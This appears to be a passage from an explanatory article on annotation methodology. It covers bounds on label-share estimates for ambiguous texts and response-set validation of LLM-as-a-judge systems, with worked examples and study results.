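Let Aᵢ be 1 for an ambiguous text and 0 for a clear one. The share then splits into a part from the clear texts and a part from the ambiguous ones:

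θ = (1/N) × Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ + (1/N) × Σ AᵢYᵢ

For the clear texts, the method assumes in its basic form that the observed label Ŷᵢ is correct. For the ambiguous texts, Yᵢ could be 0 or 1. Setting them all to 0 gives the lower bound, and setting them all to 1 gives the upper bound:

(1/N) × Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ ≤ θ ≤ (1/N) × Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ + Aᵢ]

The distance between the bounds is simply the share of texts that are ambiguous.

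In the example, A and B both marked 18 comments, disagreed on four and left 78 unmarked. If only the four disputed comments count as ambiguous, the share of sympathetic comments is between 18% and 22%. Suppose the model also marked the two comments that only B had marked. In that case, it marked 56 of the 96 clear comments, and its labels put the share between 56% and 60%. The two ranges don't overlap. Both account for doubt about the four disputed comments, but not about the good-luck wishes on which A and B agreed.

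The method lets researchers treat a text as ambiguous even when annotators agree on its label. Nakamura and colleagues advise doing so whenever researchers cannot rule out another defensible label. If the researchers noticed that "sympathetic" might or might not cover good-luck wishes, they could add those wishes to the ambiguous comments. If the two comments that only B marked were among the 36 good-luck wishes, there would be 38 ambiguous comments, and the bounds would run from 18% to 56%. That range reflects the uncertainty much better, but it depends on someone noticing the other reading, and people who share the narrow reading are the least likely to notice it.

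People can't check every text in a large collection for ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among several models as a rough sign of ambiguity and correct it with a random sample that people have read. Suppose models disagree on 10% of 10,000 texts. In a sample of 200, people find 24 ambiguous texts and the models disagree on 18. The difference of six is 3% of the sample, so the estimated share of ambiguous texts is 13%. This method won't detect any ambiguity about good-luck wishes if all the models include them and all the people exclude them.

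Nakamura and colleagues applied the bounds to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. Seven models labelled 4,525 passages from speeches, and three researchers labelled a random 200 and noted where the codebook allowed another answer. One of the researchers then reread the passages that anyone had found ambiguous or that had received different labels. In the end they counted 24 as ambiguous.

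The study used a regression to estimate how much more or less often certain groups of countries used security language. In such a regression, each passage's label moves an estimate up or down by a known amount, so researchers can find the bounds by giving the ambiguous passages the labels that move it furthest in each direction. Correcting the models with the human labels gave a fairly precise result, but the bounds were wide enough that other defensible labels could reverse the sign of an estimate. The second reading left out passages that all three researchers had labelled alike and considered clear, which is where any misreading they all shared would be. The full version of the method also corrects models' mistakes on clear texts, but it takes the correct labels from the same researchers.

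### Letting people choose more than one label

An annotator who must answer yes or no can't report that both answers seem reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make a good judge model look bad. For example, A, B and the model might all accept either label for a good-luck wish. If A and B answer no in such cases and the model answers yes, they give opposite answers despite judging the comment the same way.

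Guerdan and colleagues would instead ask for a response set, meaning every label that the person or model considers reasonable. For each comment, they calculate the share of people who include each label, do the same for repeated answers from the model, and add up the squared differences. For the good-luck wish, the people and the model always include both labels, so the total is 0. With forced answers, it would be 2, the largest possible.

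Researchers cannot recover response sets from forced answers. Ten people who answer "no" may all reject "yes" or all accept it as a second choice. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers are enough only if the task tells people what to do when more than one label fits, for example by offering "maybe" for exactly those cases. They criticise the measure that Elangovan and colleagues proposed, which compares the spread of people's answers with the spread of a model's, because it still uses forced answers.

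Guerdan and colleagues ranked eight judge models on a toxicity task. Mistral Small was best when they compared response sets, but second worst when they compared forced answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best on forced answers, but its decisions about which texts to filter out were 30% less consistent with people's. In the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 tasks and nine models, judges chosen by forced answers performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets.

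These figures show how misleading forced answers could be, not how misleading they usually are. The researchers had real response sets only from the models. For people, they had only forced answers, and they tried a range of assumptions about how often someone would also have accepted a label they had not chosen. When the models judged the fluency of summaries, the probability that a model would also accept the label it had not chosen ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

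Collecting response sets from people need not be expensive. In these experiments, 100 texts with both kinds of answer were nearly as useful for choosing a judge as complete response sets. In the sympathy example, researchers could ask A and B which labels they would accept for the 40 disputed comments. If both accepted yes for the good-luck wishes, their unanimous no would turn out to reflect a shared way of settling doubtful cases. But annotators who can't see the other reading would still list only no, so their response sets would look as certain as their original labels.
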